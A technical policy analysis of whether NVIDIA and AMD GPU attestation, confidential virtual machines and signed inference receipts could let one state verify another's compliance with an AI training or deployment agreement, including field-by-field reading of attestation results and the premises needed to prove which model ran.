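NVIDIA's documents disagreed for a while about how many Blackwell GPUs a confidential virtual machine could use. In August 2025, Nertney and Mandakolathur described a Blackwell mode with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink. The release notes from the same month limited Blackwell to one GPU per confidential virtual machine and called the limit temporary. In the forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, a user who tried eight GPUs found that NVLink did not show up, and NVIDIA promised support in a later release. The thread ends with confirmation that systems with eight B200s were working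 on the 590 driver.

NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* now lists the B200 for single-GPU and multi-GPU use. It lists the H100 and H200 for multi-GPU use too, but only in Protected PCIe mode. The April 2026 edition of NVIDIA's guide for administrators, *Deployment Guide for Confidential Computing* (Nertney, 2026), gives the same combinations. NVIDIA has since added the B300, also with up to eight GPUs and encrypted NVLink. Asad and Grunseid's tests are independent evidence that the eight-GPU arrangement works.

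At eight GPUs per server, the 10,000 H100s in the earlier example would fill 1,250 servers, and a state would have to collect at least 10,000 GPU reports, plus those for the switches. Version 3.0 of the claims list includes an optional field that identifies the physical connections between a GPU and its switches, which should let a verifier confirm that a group of GPUs and switches within one server belong together. Nothing in the list connects one server to another, so even with a complete set of valid reports, a state could not tell whether the 1,250 servers had worked on one model or on a thousand separate jobs.

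In the newest generation, Rubin, the unit grows to a whole rack. NVIDIA presents the Vera Rubin NVL72, which has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, as a single security domain that includes the connections between them. The same 10,000 GPUs would fit in 139 such racks. NVIDIA says Rubin supports confidential computing and refers readers to *Supported Platforms* for the exact configurations, but the table there lists no Rubin GPU. The claims list also has no field for a rack. It is therefore hard to tell from the public documents whether a rack will return one combined report or a separate one for each GPU, or what a combined report would contain.

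NVIDIA has also introduced what it calls confidential bare metal, in which an AI lab uses whole machines without dividing them into virtual ones. The lab operates and verifies the environment itself, and the data center's owner stays outside the trusted boundary. This probably makes the technology more attractive for training frontier models, so more of the relevant chips may run in an attestable mode. But an AI agreement would require checking the lab's own conduct, and NVIDIA describes no role for an outside verifier.

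### A sample result, line by line

The table below is a constructed example of the result for one Hopper GPU that a state has checked with its own software. The field names come from version 3.0 of NVIDIA's list, and the two version numbers are NVIDIA's examples. The other values are the expected results of a successful check. The table leaves out most of the lines about manifests.

| Field | Value | What the state could conclude |
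|---|---|---|
| `iss` | the state's own verifier | The findings do not depend on the operator's software. |
| `eat_nonce` | the number the state sent | This result belongs to the state's latest request. |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-nonce-match` | true | The GPU signed the report after the state chose the number. |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain` | valid, revocation status good | NVIDIA vouches for this chip's key and has not withdrawn its support. |
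| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-cert-chain-fwid-match` | true | The signing key belongs with the early firmware named in the report. |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-attestation-report-signature-verified` | true | Nobody changed the report after the GPU signed it. |
| `hwmodel` | GH100 | The chip is of the Hopper generation. |
| `ueid` | a long number | The state can recognize this chip if it reports again. |
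| `x-nvidia-gpu-vbios-version` | 96.00.9F.00.01 | The GPU started from this version of its firmware. |
| `x-nvidia-gpu-driver-version` | 550.90.07 | The GPU loaded the firmware that comes with this driver, but the driver itself may be a modified one. |
| `secboot` | true | The GPU accepts only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. |
| `dbgstat` | disabled | Nobody is using the GPU's debugging facilities to inspect or alter it. |
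| `measres` | success | The measured firmware and settings are ones NVIDIA allows, which very probably means that devtools mode is off. |
| `x-nvidia-overall-att-result` | true | The report passed NVIDIA's checks as a whole. |

The first six lines show that the evidence is fresh and comes from a real chip. They would look the same for any healthy NVIDIA GPU, and a state could fully automate checking them.

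According to Gu and colleagues, Protected PCIe mode requires at least VBIOS 96.00.BC.00.01 and driver 570. The sample lists earlier versions of both, so the GPU can't be one of a group of eight in that mode and is most likely the only GPU in its virtual machine. A state that expected a report from a large training server should be suspicious, even though no line in the result is false.

The versions are also out of date. For the 580 driver release in August 2025, NVIDIA set the minimum VBIOS for confidential mode on the H100 at 96.00.D9, well above the 96.00.9F in the sample. The final line can still read "true" because the old firmware matches the old manifest the verifier compared it with. A state that required minimum versions would reject this GPU until the operator updated it, and would then ask for a new report with a new nonce.

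## What an AMD accelerator certifies

AMD uses attestation in three ways that are easy to confuse. Its EPYC server CPUs sign reports about confidential virtual machines. Its Instinct data center GPUs can give evidence of their own identity and firmware. SEV-TIO lets a confidential virtual machine inspect a device, such as a GPU, before giving it access to private memory. AMD has published long technical documents on the CPUs and on SEV-TIO. Much less public material covers attestation of the GPUs, which are the chips an AI agreement would mostly be about.

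### The processor's report

AMD's counterpart to Intel's TDX is SEV-SNP, which third-generation and newer EPYC CPUs support, according to AMD's *SEV-SNP Platform Attestation Using VirTEE/SEV*. A secure processor inside the CPU signs an attestation report, which contains the usual hash of the starting software and the security patch level of each piece of the CPU's firmware.

A state with such a report can check the signature without the operator's help. The IETF's *AMD Key Distribution Service* describes a server from which a verifier requests the certificate for a particular chip at given patch levels. The certificate records those levels, so the verifier can compare them with the levels in the report. According to AMD's *Versioned Chip Endorsement Key (VCEK) Certificate and KDS* (2025), verifiers can also get the rest of the certificate chain and a list of revoked certificates.

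An AMD CPU's attestation report does not describe a GPU, and the server it comes from may contain NVIDIA accelerators or none at all. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential virtual machines, accepts AMD or Intel CPUs, pairs them with NVIDIA GPUs, and combines the evidence from both into one report.

### What AMD states about Instinct GPUs

AMD's 2025 data sheet for the MI355X, one of the MI350 series, lists secure boot, secure updates, and "Platform-Level DICE Identity & Attestation", which verifies that the GPU is authentic. DICE is a way of deriving keys during start-up. The data sheet does not specify what the GPU measures.

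AMD (2026) uses the same wording in a brochure for the MI350P, a plug-in card for ordinary servers, and recommends combining it with EPYC 9005 CPUs for confidential AI. It is unclear from the brochure whether the hardware also shields the GPU's own memory from the host, or only the virtual machine's. This would matter to a state because, if the host could have changed the data on the GPU, evidence about the virtual machine's software would not establish what the GPU computed.

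AMD makes stronger claims for the MI455X, which it launched in July 2026. AMD (2026) mentioned secure boot and encrypted links between GPUs in its launch statement. In a brochure from the same month, AMD (2026) listed device-level DICE identity and attestation, "runtime attestation", memory encryption and link encryption. In a white paper on the chip's architecture, AMD also listed a hardware root of trust, SPDM support, and a trusted execution environment (a protected area for code and data) that works with trusted I/O.

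AMD does not explain how "device-level" attestation differs from the older "platform-level" kind on the MI350 series. "Platform-level" can't simply refer to a board with eight GPUs, since AMD also uses it for the single MI350P card. "Runtime attestation" probably means that the GPU can report its state while it is working, not only at start-up. Nothing in the brochure suggests that the report would include the model or the job.

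Link encryption on the MI455X is optional, so a state that cared about it would need a measurement showing that it was on. The feature covers traffic among the 72 GPUs in AMD's Helios rack. AMD rates each GPU at 5.03 × 10^15 operations per second at 16-bit precision, about five times the H100's rate. Roughly 2,000 of them, or 28 racks, would match the peak speed of the 10,000 H100s in the earlier examples. A state would have far fewer reports to collect, but five times as much computation could go unreported for each one missing.

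### How DICE derives a device's keys

DICE stands for Device Identifier Composition Engine. It starts from a secret, U, that is unique to the chip. Suppose the chip loads two pieces of firmware in turn, F1 and F2. With h as a hash function and f as a one-way function that mixes its inputs, the chip computes

s1 = f(U, h(F1))

s2 = f(s1, h(F2)).

Code in read-only memory computes s1, blocks further access to U, and starts F1, passing it s1. F1 then hashes F2, computes s2, and passes s2 to F2. Each stage derives a key pair from its own secret.

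If an attacker replaces F1 with an altered version, h(F1) changes, and so do s1 and every later secret. The altered firmware could falsely report loading a clean F2, but it would have the wrong s1 and could not compute the right s2. Its signatures would not match the certificate for the genuine firmware.

The certificates can also carry the hashes. On its ConnectX-8 network card, NVIDIA puts a hash of the hardware configuration and the first replaceable firmware in one certificate, and a hash of the runtime firmware in the next. The key in that last certificate signs the card's SPDM measurements. The H100's attestation key, which depends on a fused secret and the early firmware, follows a similar pattern.

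Caliptra, a design described by the Open Compute Project, derives a second identity key from the factory secret and extra random data that the owner may burn into the chip on delivery. If the owner adds this data, a thief who extracted the factory secret in the supply chain could not imitate the device. Under an AI agreement the owner may be the operator, so the other state would presumably want to supervise the addition of this data or rely on the manufacturer's key instead.

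A state that knows only that Instinct GPUs use DICE can expect them to have a lasting identity and keys that depend on firmware, but it cannot tell how many stages AMD measures.

### How a virtual machine accepts a device

Under plain SEV-SNP, the CPU treats every device as untrusted and keeps it out of the virtual machine's private memory. The virtual machine has to copy data in and out of a shared buffer that the host can see, which costs time. TDISP, an industry protocol, defines how a device can prove itself and gain direct access. SEV-TIO is AMD's implementation on the CPU side. AMD (2023) explained the design in a white paper, and AMD's *SEV-TIO Firmware Interface Specification* (2025) gives the commands. The steps are roughly these:

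1. The host asks the CPU's secure processor to connect to the device. The two set up an encrypted SPDM session, using the device's identity key, and encrypt the link that will carry the data.
2. The host assigns the device to a virtual machine, and the secure processor has the device lock its configuration. From then on, a change that could endanger the virtual machine's data is either impossible or puts the device into an error state.
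3. The host passes three objects to the virtual machine: the device's certificate chain, its measurements, and an "interface report" that shows how its control registers appear in memory.
4. The virtual machine gets hashes of the same three objects from the secure processor, so it can tell if the host altered them. A flag also shows whether the secure processor obtained the measurements after the device was locked.
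5. The virtual machine, or a remote party that it consults, decides whether to trust the device. If it does, it tells the secure processor to open private memory to the device.

The interface report guards against a host that swaps the connections, for instance by mapping the registers to a different device. AMD leaves the trust decision in step 5 to the customer. Under a treaty, the customer would probably be the operator, so the other state would have to examine the three objects itself.

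One detail makes this harder. The secure processor does not ask the device to sign its measurements, because they arrive over a channel that already authenticates the device. That is enough for a virtual machine inside the same server. A state on another continent was not on that channel and would have no signature from the GPU to check. (The specification does define a code for signed measurements, so AMD may intend to offer them.)

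The specification partly remedies this by letting the host ask the secure processor for a signed statement. The statement contains an identifier for the virtual machine and hashes of the device's certificate, its measurements and the interface report. The CPU signs it with the same kind of key that it uses for SEV-SNP reports. If the operator also handed over the three hashed objects, a state could hash them, compare the results with the signed hashes, and learn which device the CPU had bound to which virtual machine. However, the state would be relying on the CPU to report the GPU's measurements, so anyone who extracted the CPU's signing key could forge the evidence about both the CPU and the GPU.

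Locking gives a state a little more than a snapshot, since the device's protected settings can't change undetected while it stays bound. But the host can unbind the device at any time without the virtual machine's agreement, reconfigure it, and bind it again. A state would notice only if it asked for new evidence.

To count GPUs, a state should count distinct device identities rather than bindings. An MI455X can be split into as many as eight partitions, each serving a separate virtual machine, and TDISP lets a host bind parts of one device separately, so eight virtual machines might present evidence from the same GPU.

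Software support was still incomplete in early 2026. Version 6.19 of Linux, the operating system that most AI servers run, added link encryption for SEV-TIO but only "skeleton" support for binding devices, according to the Linux kernel's *Merge tag 'tsm-for-6.19'*. Kardashevskiy (2026), an AMD engineer, then proposed code in *PCI/TSM* that lets a virtual machine lock and accept a device. This code belongs to the second of four planned phases, and the handling of certificates and measurements comes in the fourth. An administrator using the proposed code could accept a device with a single command before Linux had a standard way to show the device's measurements.

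TDISP is not specific to AMD's GPUs. In 2025, Gu and colleagues expected NVIDIA's Blackwell generation to support trusted I/O too, which would remove the need for shared buffers on those GPUs.

### What a measurement index contains

Searches for a measurement index (a list of what each measurement covers), reference values or a public verification service for Instinct GPUs found none.

AMD does have such an index for a different product, the Alveo MA35D video-processing card. Xilinx, a chip company that AMD bought in 2022, explains all 14 of the card's measurements in *SPDM Attestation*. The card has two main chips and a small controller, and it stores an active and a backup copy of each piece of firmware.

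| Position | Content |
|---|---|
| 1 | an identifier made of the firmware version numbers |
| 2 | versions of the security firmware |
| 3–6 | hashes of the security firmware: two chips, two copies each |
| 7 | versions of a second type of firmware |
| 8–11 | hashes of that firmware: two chips, two copies each |
| 12 | versions of the controller's firmware |
| 13–14 | hashes of the controller's firmware, two copies |

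The version numbers on the MA35D only increase, which helps a verifier detect a return to older, flawed firmware. The hashes of the backup copies would also reveal firmware that was installed but not running. The expected values go in a reference file that uses the same position numbers as the card.

The MA35D's measurements would still be useless to a rival state because the card does not support signatures. A management chip in the same server reads them over a local connection and relies on that connection being trustworthy. An operator could therefore send a distant verifier any 14 values. NVIDIA's GPUs do sign their records, but the records are mostly unexplained.

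### AMD and NVIDIA compared

An outsider can check much more about an NVIDIA accelerator than an AMD one. NVIDIA runs public services for verification, manifests and revocation, and defines each field in the result.

It is unclear whether a GPU must have confidential mode on to pass attestation. *C8s* says the GPU's attestation confirms that the mode is on. But NVIDIA's guide to its newer attestation software has separate instructions for "general GPU attestation" without confidential computing. A GPU with the mode off may therefore be able to pass, although the start-up sequence in NVIDIA's earlier documents suggested otherwise. A state should not treat a passing result as proof that the mode is on until NVIDIA explains which record shows the difference.

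The AMD column below describes only Instinct GPUs, because an EPYC report would cover several of these points for the CPU and its virtual machine but not for the accelerator.

| Subject | AMD Instinct | NVIDIA data center GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | DICE identity on the MI350 series and MI455X | unique device identifier, with certificates leading to NVIDIA's root |
| Firmware | secure boot; no public list of measurements found | signed hashes, plus driver and VBIOS versions |
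| Configuration | TDISP provides for measured settings and an interface report; no list found for the MI455X | some records cover settings, but the public manifests do not identify them |
| Confidential mode | trusted execution environment on the MI455X; no documented indicator found | no separate field; a pass very probably rules out devtools mode but may not prove that the mode is on |
| Public reference values | none found | signed manifests on a public server |
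| Workload content | none described | none: no field for weights, training data or programs |

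## Why a valid report leaves the treaty claims open

Suppose an operator runs two clusters, A and B, each with 10,000 H100s in 1,250 servers. The hardware, firmware versions and settings are identical. Cluster A serves a chatbot to the public. Cluster B is training the earlier example model, which takes 3.6 × 10^25 operations and so breaks an agreement with a limit of 10^25. Another state sends a nonce to every GPU, collects 20,000 reports and checks them on its own computers, and they all pass.

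Each report has the form

r = (id, n, m, s),

where id is the device's identity with its certificates, n is the nonce, m is the set of measurements and version numbers, and s is the signature. The value of m is the same for every GPU in both clusters. The identities and nonces differ, and so do the signatures that depend on them. The job appears nowhere.

The state can tell cluster A from cluster B, because it can recognize individual chips, but it can't tell which cluster is training. If the operator swapped the two jobs overnight and the state asked again, only the nonces and the signatures over them would change. The state chose the nonces itself, so nothing it computes from the reports could reveal the swap. In terms of probability, the reports from cluster B are exactly as likely if B is training as if it is serving:

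P(r | training) / P(r | serving) = 1.

Under Bayes' rule, the state should multiply its earlier odds by this ratio. If it put the chance that B was training at 20% before asking, it should still put it at 20% afterwards.

Real clusters are rarely this similar. NVIDIA warns that permanently disabling a faulty memory channel on a GPU changes its measurements, and some older drivers then fail attestation. But that difference comes from a hardware fault, not from the job. An operator might also serve a small chatbot from single GPUs and train on groups of eight, which would give the state a hint about which job is running. But an operator with something to hide could choose the same settings for both.

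Of the 64 unexplained records, those that the verifier compares with a manifest probably do not depend on the job. NVIDIA publishes the allowed values before the operator has chosen a job, so a record that varied with the weights or the training data would fail to match. A record that the verifier ignores could in principle vary with the job, but NVIDIA has published nothing to suggest that any does.

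The state would have to make at least one of four inferences to support a treaty claim with valid reports: from a device's condition at one moment to its history, from the platform to the program running on it, from one device to the whole fleet, or from genuine firmware to an honest operator. Each inference depends on a premise that the reports do not establish.

### From a moment to a history

A report describes a GPU's state at about the time the GPU produces it. To learn what the GPU did over a month, a country would need to know that the measured state lasted all month and that the GPU recorded its work.

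De Oliveira Nunes, Jakkamsetti and colleagues (2020), in *On the TOCTOU Problem in Remote Attestation*, studied part of this gap in small embedded devices. An ordinary check shows a device's software only at the moment of the check, so altered software could falsify a sensor's readings and then erase itself before the next check. They added a small piece of hardware that logs when the program memory last changed and includes the log in the evidence, so the verifier can tell how long the current software has been in place.

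NVIDIA's GPUs already have some protection against firmware changes, because secure boot blocks them until the next reset. But the attestation result doesn't include the time of the last reset. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to show that firmware was present continuously, including a counter that advances whenever the chip runs without properly signed firmware, queries at random times, and electricity meters.

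Even a continuous record of the firmware would not be enough. Someone who wants to falsify a sensor's readings has to change its software, but the operator of cluster B changes nothing, because the approved firmware can run the prohibited training. If the state checked every GPU in the cluster daily during the 84-day run, it would collect 840,000 reports, all valid and accurate.

### From the platform to the program

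The state can infer which program is running only if the device has measured that program, or if the parts it has measured prevent any other program from running.

On a simple device, the firmware may be more or less the whole program, so its hash goes a long way toward identifying what the device does. A GPU is a general-purpose machine, and NVIDIA supplies the same firmware to customers who run chatbots, weather models and drug simulations, so the hash doesn't identify the workload. Birkholz and colleagues describe the purpose of attestation as finding out whether the other end of a communication is in an "intended operating state", which for a data center GPU means being ready to run whatever the customer sends.

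Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested evidence that does include a measurement of the model. The experiment used a software imitation of a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that stores and signs measurements. One register held a stand-in for the hash of an AI model. The evidence passed when the register held the expected value. When Sokolov substituted a different value, the signature was still valid but the comparison with the expected value failed, so the verifier could see that the model had changed. Sokolov also tied a record of an AI agent's action to the signed evidence, and a record with a forged outcome failed the check.

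The experiment used neither a real security chip nor a real model, so it demonstrates the logic but not a working safeguard. The method also depends on someone deciding to measure the model. Sokolov notes that not all deployments do this today. NVIDIA's GPU reports don't include a measurement of the model.

### From one device to the fleet

A GPU report supports a statement about one chip, but the training cap covers every model. To verify the cap from such reports, the state would also have to know that its list of chips is complete and account for all the work those chips did.

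*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that this accounting would require a receipt for every workload in a developer's data centers. The receipts would have to show that no workload contributed to a training run above the limit, and that the workloads' operations add up to the data centers' total capacity. NVIDIA's GPU reports list neither workloads nor operations, so a state can't use them to calculate that total.

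Complete accounts of the chips at some sites would still leave activity at other sites unverified. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) acknowledges that the specially equipped chips it proposes could support claims about one data center but not about activity elsewhere. Suppose the operator owns 12,000 H100s and declares 10,000. At 50% utilization, the other 2,000 could perform 10^25 operations in about 117 days. The state would notice if a declared GPU stopped responding, but it can't send a nonce to a GPU it doesn't know exists.

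The same problem arises on a smaller scale inside a known cluster, where chips that report might work alongside chips that do not. Baker and colleagues suggest having the reporting chips check that their neighbors follow the same protocol. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) instead proposes that the verifier hash and timestamp all data entering or leaving the cluster. The operator would later have to show that its declared work accounts for that traffic. Either approach would add evidence that GPU attestation does not provide.

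### From genuine firmware to an honest operator

If secure boot works, an operator can't substitute its own firmware. A verifier could infer something about the operator's conduct from this only if the genuine firmware prevented what the agreement prohibits. NVIDIA's documents describe no such restriction. As far as anyone outside the company can tell, the firmware runs prohibited training jobs the same way it runs permitted ones.

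Sokolov separates the question of whether the platform was in the claimed state from the question of whether the action was authorized. Each question has three possible answers, and all nine combinations can occur. A machine can therefore pass every platform check while doing something nobody authorized. In Sokolov's scheme, a separate signed record and a written policy provide the evidence of authorization. An AI agreement would likewise need its own rule and its own record of what the operator ran.

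The same gap exists in commercial use. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists a malicious software image from the model provider among the things that confidential computing does not protect against. Attestation can show that the image is the one the provider approved, but not that the provider meant well.

### Who distrusts whom

Confidential computing works commercially because the parties have different interests. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes three parties. The model's owner worries that the server operator will steal the weights, the operator worries that the tenant's code is malicious, and the data's owner trusts neither of the others to keep the data private. Beforehand, they can agree on signed software, permitted network connections and logging rules. The model's owner can also withhold the decryption key until the attestation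 evidence passes.

A cloud customer can withhold the key to its data until the GPU passes attestation. A state verifying a treaty has no such key, because the operator already has the weights and the training data and can start the job whether or not the GPU passes. Any consequences of failing the state's check would have to come from the agreement.

NVIDIA's threat model assigns seven roles, none of which is an outside inspector. The table shows the five roles with the most influence over the evidence. The last column is a guess at who would fill each role if a state-backed lab trained models in its own data center.

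| Role | What NVIDIA's model relies on it to do | Likely holder under an AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | define the approved workload | the operator |
| Platform operator | launch the machines correctly and keep them available | the operator |
| Application developer | follow the rules on authorization and logging | the operator |
| Key-release authority | enforce the policy and support audits | the operator, unless the agreement gives the role to an inspectorate |
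| Confidential-computing software provider | supply correct software and verifiable measurements | NVIDIA or another supplier |

In a cloud, several organizations would divide roles such as tenant and host, and one might expose another's misconduct. Under a treaty, the party suspected of cheating may be both tenant and host. Confidential mode would then protect that party's work from its own staff, which gives the other state little assurance.

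The clearest example is the confidential bare metal that NVIDIA offers to AI labs, where the lab's own host software and administrators remain trusted, although an inspector would most want to check them. NVIDIA also has a design for running a provider's model inside a customer's facilities. Its stated aims include protecting the provider's secrets from the administrators there, and it does not cover training or fine-tuning.

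The operator can also refuse to answer. NVIDIA accepts in its threat model that whoever runs the platform can switch off a machine, block its network connection or decline to start a virtual machine. A commercial customer would treat this as an outage and perhaps change supplier, but a state verifying a treaty would not know whether the cause was a power failure or a violation. Baker and colleagues note that an agreement could make refusal to cooperate a violation in itself, or treat it as presumptive evidence of a more serious one, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

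### Physical possession of the machines

The thought experiment assumed that nobody had tampered with the hardware, and manufacturers' guarantees depend on a similar assumption. After researchers used physical access to a server to defeat its memory encryption, AMD responded in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it did not plan to provide mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) includes basic physical attacks among the threats that the H100's confidential mode should resist, but excludes sophisticated ones. NVIDIA's later threat model excludes physical attacks without qualification.

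These are reasonable limits for a cloud product. Gu and colleagues explain that sophisticated physical attacks on a modern GPU are difficult and likely to destroy the chip. A cloud company that tried one would risk its hardware and its reputation to read one customer's data. A state that owns thousands of GPUs could sacrifice some of them, would have no customers to lose, and could keep trying for years. A report from such a state's data center is therefore weaker evidence than an identical report from a commercial cloud.

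No chip is likely to withstand a determined state indefinitely, so Ansari argues for a standard of tamper evidence instead of absolute tamper-proofing. As with nuclear inspections, the aim is for inspectors to find out that someone interfered. Baker and colleagues also treat tamper-evident secure boot as a minimum for verification that relies on the chips themselves, and propose supporting it with random inspections and security cameras.

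Such measures would make the reports more trustworthy, but they would not supply the four missing premises. For example, intact seals on every server in cluster B would show only that nobody had opened the machines during the prohibited training run.

### Three objections

However, firmware can do more than start a GPU. It could log each job, count operations or refuse to run certain work, and attestation would then show that this firmware was in place. In the thought experiment, m would include a value that depends on the job, so the reports from the two clusters would differ. Some of what this would require already exists. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for operations, memory accesses and traffic between GPUs, although their designers meant them for debugging, not for use against a dishonest owner.

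Attestation reports could certify new firmware that records an operator's work, but nobody has yet specified or vetted firmware for this purpose. The two states would have to agree on what it records, and each would want to examine the firmware's code. They would also need confidence that it could recognize work that an operator had disguised. Baker and colleagues list this as an open research challenge, since an operator may obscure both its code and the location of the model and data. Attestation would still be essential, because without it a state could not know that the agreed firmware was running, but the finding about the operator's work would come from the firmware.

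Existing reports do give a state some information about capacity. They identify the chip model and let the state count distinct chips, so it can calculate the most computation the declared fleet could have done. The 10,000 H100s in each cluster would take more than six years to exceed a limit of 10^27 operations, so under that limit the state could clear both clusters for the coming year without knowing what either was doing. This is how Scher and Thiergart would rule out facilities that could not support a large training run.

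This calculation helps only when the cap is high compared with the size of the fleet. At a limit of 10^25, the same chips could complete a prohibited run in 23 days, so the calculation could not rule out a violation by either cluster. Because the two clusters have the same capacity, it always gives the same result for both. It also requires a complete list of chips, and it does not help verify the claims about model identity or workload type.

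A more worrying objection is that attestation could leave a state worse informed, because NVIDIA designed it for confidential mode, which hides the work the state wants to verify. Nertney explains that the H100 disables its performance counters in full confidential mode because someone could use them to infer what the GPU is doing. The same mode limits the server's remote-management controller to anonymous information about the card's health. Encryption between chips would also hamper devices that record network traffic. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators could disclose some keys under controlled conditions, or leave the mode off in normal operation and turn it on for occasional tests of a small share of the hardware. With the second option, the state would have evidence from confidential mode for only that share.

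The objection holds for an inspector who relies on the GPU's own counters or on readable network traffic, but not if the measured software reports on the work from inside the protected environment, where the program and data are unencrypted. Some secrecy would be necessary anyway, since few operators would let a rival state read their weights. Baker and colleagues describe how confidential computing could let a verifier run tests on a model without either side seeing the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety evaluations of this general kind with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software.

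## Establishing which model ran

Of the claims a treaty would need to verify, attestation comes closest to supporting the claim that a particular model ran. A state can check this claim without a complete list of chips. The claim depends mainly on which file a program loaded, and a hash can record that. NVIDIA's GPU reports have no field for the weights, but software on the same machine can hash them and include the hash in evidence that the CPU signs.

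*Laminator* (2024) described signed records that tie an output to a model and an input, for small models running on a CPU. *PAL*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to language models. Its prototype runs in an Intel TDX virtual machine with one NVIDIA H100, so it needs no new hardware. However, it depends on several properties of the software, which the operator would normally choose.

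### Five premises

Suppose evaluators have tested a model and recorded E, the hash of its weights. Later, an operator's service answers question x with y. To conclude that the tested weights produced y, a state needs five premises:

1. The GPU is genuine and in confidential mode.
2. The CPU's signed measurements cover the operating system, the GPU driver, the supporting libraries and the application that serves the model.
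3. The virtual machine's encrypted session leads to the same GPU that signed the report.
4. The measured application hashes the weights it loads and puts the hash into signed evidence.
5. Nothing else can supply weights or answers to the service.

If all five premises hold and the reported hash equals E, the service used the tested weights. A valid GPU report supports most of premise 1, but it may not prove that confidential mode is on. The other four premises need more evidence.

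Premise 2 would close the gap that NVIDIA's attestation leaves around the kernel driver. The driver runs inside the confidential virtual machine, so the CPU can measure it with the rest of the starting software. But the application may arrive later. *C8s* uses Kubernetes, a common system for running programs across many machines, which delivers programs in packages called container images. In its default arrangement, the CPU measures the virtual machine at launch, and the machine downloads the container image afterwards. *C8s* offers three remedies:

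- The measured configuration contains a list of permitted image hashes, and the machine refuses any other image.
- The measured configuration contains a customer's public key, and the machine accepts only images that the customer has signed.
- The image stays encrypted, and a separate service releases the key only to a machine that passes attestation.

The second remedy is the default for platforms with many customers because it avoids rebuilding the configuration for each new program. Under a treaty, an operator that held the signing key could sign any image it liked, so an inspectorate or both states jointly would have to hold the key instead. The third remedy protects the image from theft but does not prove which image is running. A fixed list suits a treaty best, although the states would have to update it whenever the software changed.

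A verifier could also overlook this gap by accepting incomplete evidence. Intel's TDX has one register for the launch measurement and four more that software can extend while the machine runs. In *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026), a draft specification for signed records of AI answers, the last two of those four registers hold the measurements of the application and its supporting software, but are optional. A verifier that doesn't require them may learn only that the platform started correctly.

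A fully measured machine may still let people log in. *ENCLAVEX* (Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a Kubernetes administrator can open a command line inside a confidential virtual machine and act there with full privileges. In the paper's design, a measured component of the operating system hashes the running AI application, and a separate service releases secret keys only to an application with the right hash. The design also disables the functions that would let an administrator copy the application's memory. Under a treaty, the administrator works for the operator, so the state would probably want the approved image to have no remote login.

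For premise 3, Chantasantitam and colleagues include the key exchange between the virtual machine and the GPU in the CPU's evidence. According to *C8s*, confidential mode also ties a GPU's protected memory to one virtual machine at a time, so another virtual machine can't write to it. Chantasantitam and colleagues checked their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for attacks on security protocols, but they treated the virtual machine and its GPU as a single trusted unit and did not model an operator who reassigns the GPU. They also excluded physical swaps, which a state with its own data centers could attempt.

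Premise 4 depends on the order in which the application loads and hashes the weights. If it hashed them on disk and then read them again to load them, the operator could change the file in between. The prototype avoids this by copying its inputs into the virtual machine's protected memory before measuring them.

Premise 5 is the hardest to establish because it is a negative claim. The approved program might accept a second set of weights through a configuration file or a software flaw. It might also send the question to another computer and return that computer's answer. No hash can exclude either possibility, so someone has to read the program. Chantasantitam and colleagues built their prototype on PyTorch and Hugging Face's libraries. These are large, and a careful state would have to examine them too. It would also have to confirm that the measured program was built from the code it had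 read. *C8s* mentions a build system that runs in a protected environment and signs a statement linking the source code to the finished image.

### From evaluated weights to a served answer

A complete check might run as follows for a model with 8 billion parameters, whose weights take up about 15 gigabytes.

1. Evaluators run safety tests inside a confidential virtual machine. The signed result contains E, the hash of the test questions and the hash of the score. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes putting such results in a public registry, so that users can later check that they are talking to the audited model. Its prototype ran standard benchmarks on Llama 3.1.
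2. The two states examine a serving program and approve V, the hash of a virtual machine image that contains the program and everything it needs.
3. The operator starts a virtual machine from that image. The CPU measures it, and the virtual machine sets up its session with the GPU and obtains the GPU's report.
4. The program copies the weights into protected memory, hashes them, and loads them onto the GPU. It also creates a signing key, and the CPU's signed evidence includes a hash of the public half.
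5. The state's computer sends a question x and a nonce. The program replies with y and a receipt, which contains the nonce, the hash of the weights, and the hashes of x and y.
6. The state checks that the CPU measured V, that the GPU's report is valid, that the receipt's signature matches the key in the CPU's evidence, and that the nonce and all the hashes are right. The hash of the weights has to equal E.

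Without any one of the premises, the operator has a way to cheat that these checks would miss.

| Missing premise | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| 1. Genuine GPU in confidential mode | Connect a device that receives the tested weights but computes with others, or alter the data in an unprotected GPU. |
| 2. CPU measures all relevant software | Run a modified application that puts E in every receipt, whatever it loads. |
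| 3. Session leads to the GPU that signed | Obtain a valid report from one GPU and send the work to a different device. |
| 4. Program hashes the weights | Load any weights into the approved program. |
| 5. No other source of weights or answers | Load the tested weights, then answer from a second model. |

In the prototype, obtaining fresh evidence from the CPU and GPU took about a second, which is too slow to repeat for every answer on a busy service. Signing receipts with the key from step 4, inside the virtual machine, is much faster. A valid receipt shows that a key belonging to the measured program signed it. But as Tsyrulnikov explains, the CPU's evidence then usually dates from when the program started. The state would therefore have to ask for new CPU evidence from time to time.

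Tsyrulnikov's format can't carry out the whole check because its receipts cover only the CPU side, and the draft forbids presenting them as evidence that a GPU was in confidential mode. *KNOX* (2026), a design for a controlled environment for AI models, signs the GPU's evidence together with the hashes of the weights, input and output, which is closer to what a treaty would need. Tsyrulnikov's receipts also use Ed25519, an elliptic-curve signature scheme, so the uncertainty over the weaknesses disclosed in December 2026 applies to them too.

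A receipt covers a single answer. If the operator could recognize the state's questions, it could send them to a machine running the declared model and use a different model for everyone else. The state could disguise its questions, or the agreement could require the operator to give every user a receipt and let independent organizations collect and check them.

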